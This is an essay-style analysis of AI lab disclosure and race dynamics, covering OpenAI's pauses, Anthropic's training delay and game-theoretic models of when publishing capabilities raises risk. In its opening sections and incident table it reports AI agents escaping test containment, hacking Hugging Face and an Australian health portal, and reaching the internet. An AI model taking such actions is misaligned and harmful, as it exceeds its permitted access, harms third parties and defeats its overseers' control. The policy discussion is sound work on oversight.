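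This time the public learned of the pause while it was still under way, but outsiders may not have heard everything. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) reports that the research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the same weekend. OpenAI did not answer his questions about it.

On 28 September, OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The researchers' concerns seem enough to explain the delay, but the timing was also convenient for the company to appear careful.

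### Who made OpenAI disclose more?

Exposure made AI companies more open. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company*. They might eventually have done so without the scandal, since their victims could also have gone public, but the timing suggests the scandal helped.

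OpenAI's disclosure was still selective. By the time California sued in November, the company had publicly reported only 27, about a third, of the more than 80 losses of control it had admitted to the state, according to the complaint as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. OpenAI was still working through months of records, so it may not have been ready to publish the rest.

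OpenAI signed its agreements with four outside evaluators on the day California sued it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* presents this as the result of political pressure and notes that OpenAI cited its commitments under September's White House accord. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, gives the company more credit because nobody was forcing it to act. The agreements must have taken longer than a day to negotiate, so the lawsuit can't be the whole explanation. On 12 September, Altman had promised to give evaluators access, after Anthropic made a similar promise, so competition between the two companies is at least as likely a cause as public pressure.

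### The statement against Anthropic and its training delay

On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promises to pause on its own if necessary. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl signed, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

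Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's pause, which followed a series of incidents.

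The statement may have influenced Amodei, particularly because Anthropic was preparing to go public and would not want investors to think it reckless. But he had been calling for a slowdown since at least September, and he may also have hoped that other companies would follow. Only people inside Anthropic know whether the delay would have happened without the statement.

The six-week delay to Anthropic's big training run would have been a small victory in any case. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's researchers can keep making progress with smaller experiments while the run waits.

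Anthropic's critics objected to things the company had said and done in public, including its own warnings, so the statement did not expose a secret. A rival that had issued no warnings or promises would have given them less to quote.

### Did the public learn in time?

The public could influence a decision only if it heard about the problem before the company had decided. OpenAI's disclosures and Anthropic's announcement varied widely in their timing relative to the companies' decisions.

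| Event | When the company knew | When outsiders learned | What the company had yet to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models reach the internet during tests | By 26 May | 26 August | Nothing about those tests |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July for the break-in, 21 July for OpenAI's role | How to make later tests safer |
| OpenAI pauses training for two weeks | Late July | 18 August | When to start its largest run |
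| Astra may have critical hacking abilities | 7 August | 7 August | Whether to release it |
| An agent enters an Australian government health portal | 11 August, for a June incident | 10 September, when OpenAI told the government | How to prevent a repeat |
| An agent reaches a public chatbot | 20 September | 25 September | When to resume training |
| Anthropic delays its next model | Unknown | 30 November | What to fix before January |

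Nobody outside OpenAI could have objected beforehand to the tests that led to the incidents of May, June and July, because nobody outside knew about them. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to see how well the models could hack. The public might well have accepted that as a sensible way to measure a danger, but it might also have asked who else was at risk.

The later disclosures came early enough that public objections could, in theory, have made a difference. The public had its best chance with Astra, when people had almost four weeks to object before the release. But they had no vote on it, and Congress was unlikely to pass a law in a month. The White House also kept its testing framework secret, so people who wanted to object couldn't find out what standard the model had to meet.

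## Whether disclosure makes an AI race more dangerous

If OpenAI had disclosed in May that its models were reaching the internet during tests, its competitors would have found out along with the public. A law that forces companies to disclose more may therefore help rivals and careless developers as well as voters. In 2015, Scott Alexander raised this problem about published code, but a milder version applies even when a company publishes only what its models can do.

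### Bostrom's types of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Nick Bostrom (2016) considered openness about code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He thought openness about goals and safety measures was plausibly good for both present and future generations. He worried more about openness about code, science and "possibly capability", because it could make the race closer just before somebody builds superintelligent AI. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leader can be ahead only in computing power and data.

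A leader with close competitors can't easily pause. Bostrom imagines a team that has a working AI but needs six more months to design and test a way of controlling it. If a competitor is three months behind, the team has to choose between skipping that work and losing its lead. It faces the same choice if the only available safety measure makes its AI much slower. Downloadable models are only about four months behind the leader, so a leader that stopped for six months today might fall behind models that anyone can run.

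A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include a reckless one. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent with three competitors and 65 per cent with ten.

Bostrom also saw an advantage in a closer race, because a small group would find it harder to keep all the benefits of AI. He favoured partial openness, in which outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. This is close to transparency of purpose. He worried mostly about shared code and ideas, and a test score contains neither, though it can still change how hard a rival competes.

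### A race in which teams can cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied this with a simple mathematical model. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to µ. The team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

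A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, because a team can gain at most one point by abandoning all its precautions.

With two teams, the safety level of the winner depends on what the teams know:

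- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, s = µ/(2e).
- If each team knows only its own capability, s = c/(1 + e).
- If both teams know both capabilities, s = Δ/e, where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.

If a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

The formula for public capabilities follows from the weaker team's incentive to reduce safety. If the leader chooses safety level s, the weaker team can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader has to lower its safety until the weaker team gains nothing by overtaking it, which happens at s = Δ/e.

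Suppose that e is 1, µ is 2, team A has a capability of 1.6 and team B has 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, A chooses a safety level of 0.8 and B chooses 0.6. A wins because its capability minus its safety level is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for B, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If both capabilities are public, A sees that its lead is 0.4 and cuts its safety level to 0.4. A still wins, but the chance of disaster rises to 60 per cent.

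If B's capability were only 0.4, publication would instead reduce the risk from 20 per cent to zero, because A would see that B could not catch up and would take every precaution.

Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Neither capability known | Each team knows its own | Both capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
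| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

AI developers learn what their own models can do by testing them, so a disclosure law would make this private knowledge public. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between two teams, publishing capabilities multiplies the risk by about seven when the teams are bitter rivals and capabilities vary widely. This is because a dangerous winner must be weak when capabilities are private, which requires both teams to be weak, whereas the teams only have to be close in capability when capabilities are public. But publication reduces the risk when enmity is milder and the range of capabilities is narrow. Armstrong and colleagues note this exception, although they summarise their result as more information increasing the danger.

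### When luck matters

The better score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck by making the chance that a state wins

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference in scores and m is what they call decisiveness. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6 and almost always if m is 50.

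They found that public capabilities were more dangerous than private ones only when decisiveness and enmity were both high. In the example they plotted, the result switched at an m of about 6. When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by giving up safety, even against a close rival. Closely matched states take the greatest risks when the race is decisive, and they increase their precautions fastest as the race becomes less decisive.

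Historical examples from Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that disclosure can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviets had four, so accurate information might have slowed that race. But the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 persuaded President Eisenhower to hurry a satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals to build their own. The secrecy may have prevented a race, but it also left South Africans unable to object to the bomb.

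It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. More computing power improves models fairly predictably, which suggests a high m. But Meta has spent enormous sums and its Avocado model still did worse than rival models, so money and chips don't fully determine which models perform best. A small lead could also become decisive if the first company to automate its research quickly left the others behind.

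A wide gap between competitors may also make a race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models technology races and, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, finds that a wider gap brings more risk when enmity is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human participants made more unsafe choices when they fell behind, although they made fewer when the risk to themselves was high. If a company disclosed its lead, it might feel safe enough to slow down while its rivals became more reckless.

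These models include no voters, customers or regulators, so disclosure informs only the competitors. This is a more basic limitation for Hibbard's argument, because the models can show the harm disclosure might do but not the benefit he wanted from it.

### Checking whether a rival has slowed down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Each of their companies still had reason to fear that another would secretly keep racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), examines when such companies could slow down together without a government forcing them.

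In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1. A disaster can end both firms' profits, but only if either firm's AI goes beyond what safety research can handle. The firms can keep to the safe speed if each expects the other to start racing as soon as it discovers cheating.

Secrecy delays the discovery that a firm is racing. If the firm's progress stays hidden for a time L, it can build a lead of L(1 − g), where g is the speed of a firm that does safety research, as a fraction of full speed. If that speed is half of full speed, six months of secrecy gives the racing firm a lead worth three months of full-speed work. When the risk of disaster is low, firms race however much they know about each other. When it is high, they can cooperate despite any delay. At intermediate risk,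 they can cooperate only if the delay is short enough.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. They reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues because the firms in their model can respond to each other over time. Although a firm might cut corners if it learns that its rival is close, it might also keep a promise if it learns that the rival has kept its own.

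They may even underestimate the case for disclosure. In this part of their model, AI creates risk only once a firm deploys it, but one of the models that OpenAI's agents used to break into Hugging Face was an internal prototype. However, an evaluator could reassure competitors in confidence, so companies in the model have a reason to disclose to each other without telling the public.

### What rivals already know

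Kokotajlo expects foreign spies to learn much of what a developer hides, as Soviet spies did with the atomic bomb. He adds in the AI Futures Project essay that company leaders and officials will probably exaggerate the harm of disclosure, and that explaining why a model is safe would not help China build one faster.

His other reply, that rivals are already racing nearly as hard as they can, has become less convincing since he made it in 2025, because OpenAI has twice paused some of its training and Anthropic has delayed a model. A company that has slowed down can speed up again if a competitor announces a breakthrough.

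Spying may also do less to equalise competitors within the United States. The commenter on the AI Futures Project essay who worried that disclosures would reveal promising research directions doubted that American companies spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. If a company reported a sudden improvement at week-long software tasks, its rivals would know that the problem could be solved and might move researchers to it. Outside access to the model could also help them through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

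The commenter thought the disagreement might depend on how large this speed-up would be, which neither side estimated. Another participant replied that a rule for every company should be judged by its effect on the whole industry. A company that discloses alone gives information away, but under a common rule it also learns about its competitors. An American rule would not bind Chinese companies, however. The commenter also suspected that companies with good security tend to spend more on safety, in which case the careful companies would lose the most from transparency.

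Distillation is easier to limit. The commenter accepted that, under Kokotajlo's plan for monitored access, people could use AI to help them check perhaps 0.1 per cent of the conversations.

### Secrecy can weaken a developer

During the Cold War, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) argued that openness could make a country stronger than its secretive rivals. He used "openness" to mean public access to the information people need for public decisions. He conceded that openness would also help adversaries, but expected the open country to gain more.

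Secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing a project's mistakes and correcting them. When experts inside a secret project disagree, the more influential side may win, especially if the truth would embarrass someone powerful. Secrecy also protects waste and corruption. Kantrowitz thought these problems would grow over time, but that a normally open society could use secrecy successfully in a short emergency.

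It is unclear how quickly such a decline happens, or whether it always does. The NSA has worked in secret for decades without obviously becoming incompetent, and private companies routinely hide products until they are ready. A secret AI project might also last only months, too short a time for an institution to decline much. But a few dozen people can misjudge a model's safety in an afternoon, so losing outside criticism could matter immediately.

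### Total research transparency

*AI 2040: Plan A*, from Kokotajlo's group, goes much further than his earlier proposals. Under its "total research transparency", everyone could see almost anything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Customer data would stay private, and the weights would be locked away even from the researchers.

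A METR employee explains the attraction on the blog Planned Obsolescence. For a report on the risks of internal AI, METR had to explain in advance why each fact it wanted to publish was relevant. It could ask about dangers it already suspected, but could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A friend of the employee compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking whether the owner knows of any unlocked doors.

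With total transparency, outsiders could look for problems nobody had thought to ask about. Researchers at competing companies could point out when a developer broke a rule, and it would be much harder for a company to hide secret loyalties in a model that a government relied on.

The employee admits that the proposal would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and erase much of the United States' lead over China. The proposal makes sense mainly as part of the plan's agreement for the two countries to regulate frontier AI jointly. If one country published all its methods while the other kept racing, Bostrom's worry would fully apply. The employee expects the world to end up with something more limited, based on outside audits.

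### What to publish

Without such an agreement, governments can still require companies to publish information that is worth much more to the public than to a competitor.

| Information | Value to the public | Value to a rival | What the arguments favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a model exists | High, since nobody can object to an unknown project | Low to moderate, as a sign of progress | Publish soon after internal use begins |
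| Its purpose | High | Usually low, unless it reveals a research strategy | Publish a plain summary |
| Capability scores | High for major advances | Moderate, and possibly high in a close race | Publish broad results and give officials the sensitive details |
| Safety case | High, because experts can look for mistakes | Low, apart from details of safeguards | Publish with narrow redactions |
| Training methods | Low for most people, high for safety researchers | Very high | Show them to independent evaluators |
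| Weights | Low for judging what the developer is doing | Very high | Keep them secure and offer monitored access |

An AI system's purpose is the easiest thing to disclose safely, because a plain summary would tell competitors little they hadn't already guessed. A military use could be more sensitive, but a government can disclose that it uses AI to choose targets without naming the targets.

Capability scores are the hardest information to disclose safely. In the race models, developers may cut corners when they know that a rival is just behind, which is a reason to avoid publishing precise rankings. Reporting broad categories might avoid some of this risk. A company could say that a model can do a month of a researcher's work unaided, without giving the exact score that shows whether it is ahead. Officials and evaluators could see the precise results, including any that would help someone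 build a weapon. Companies already weaken their case for keeping all capability information secret when they advertise that an unreleased model is "significantly more capable" than the one on sale.

Sharing methods could become worthwhile if a rival gave something in return. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the leading country shares some discoveries and the country behind it agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The leading country could stop sharing discoveries if the other cheated, but it could not take back model weights it had already published. Anyone who had copied them could remove the safeguards and run the model in secret.
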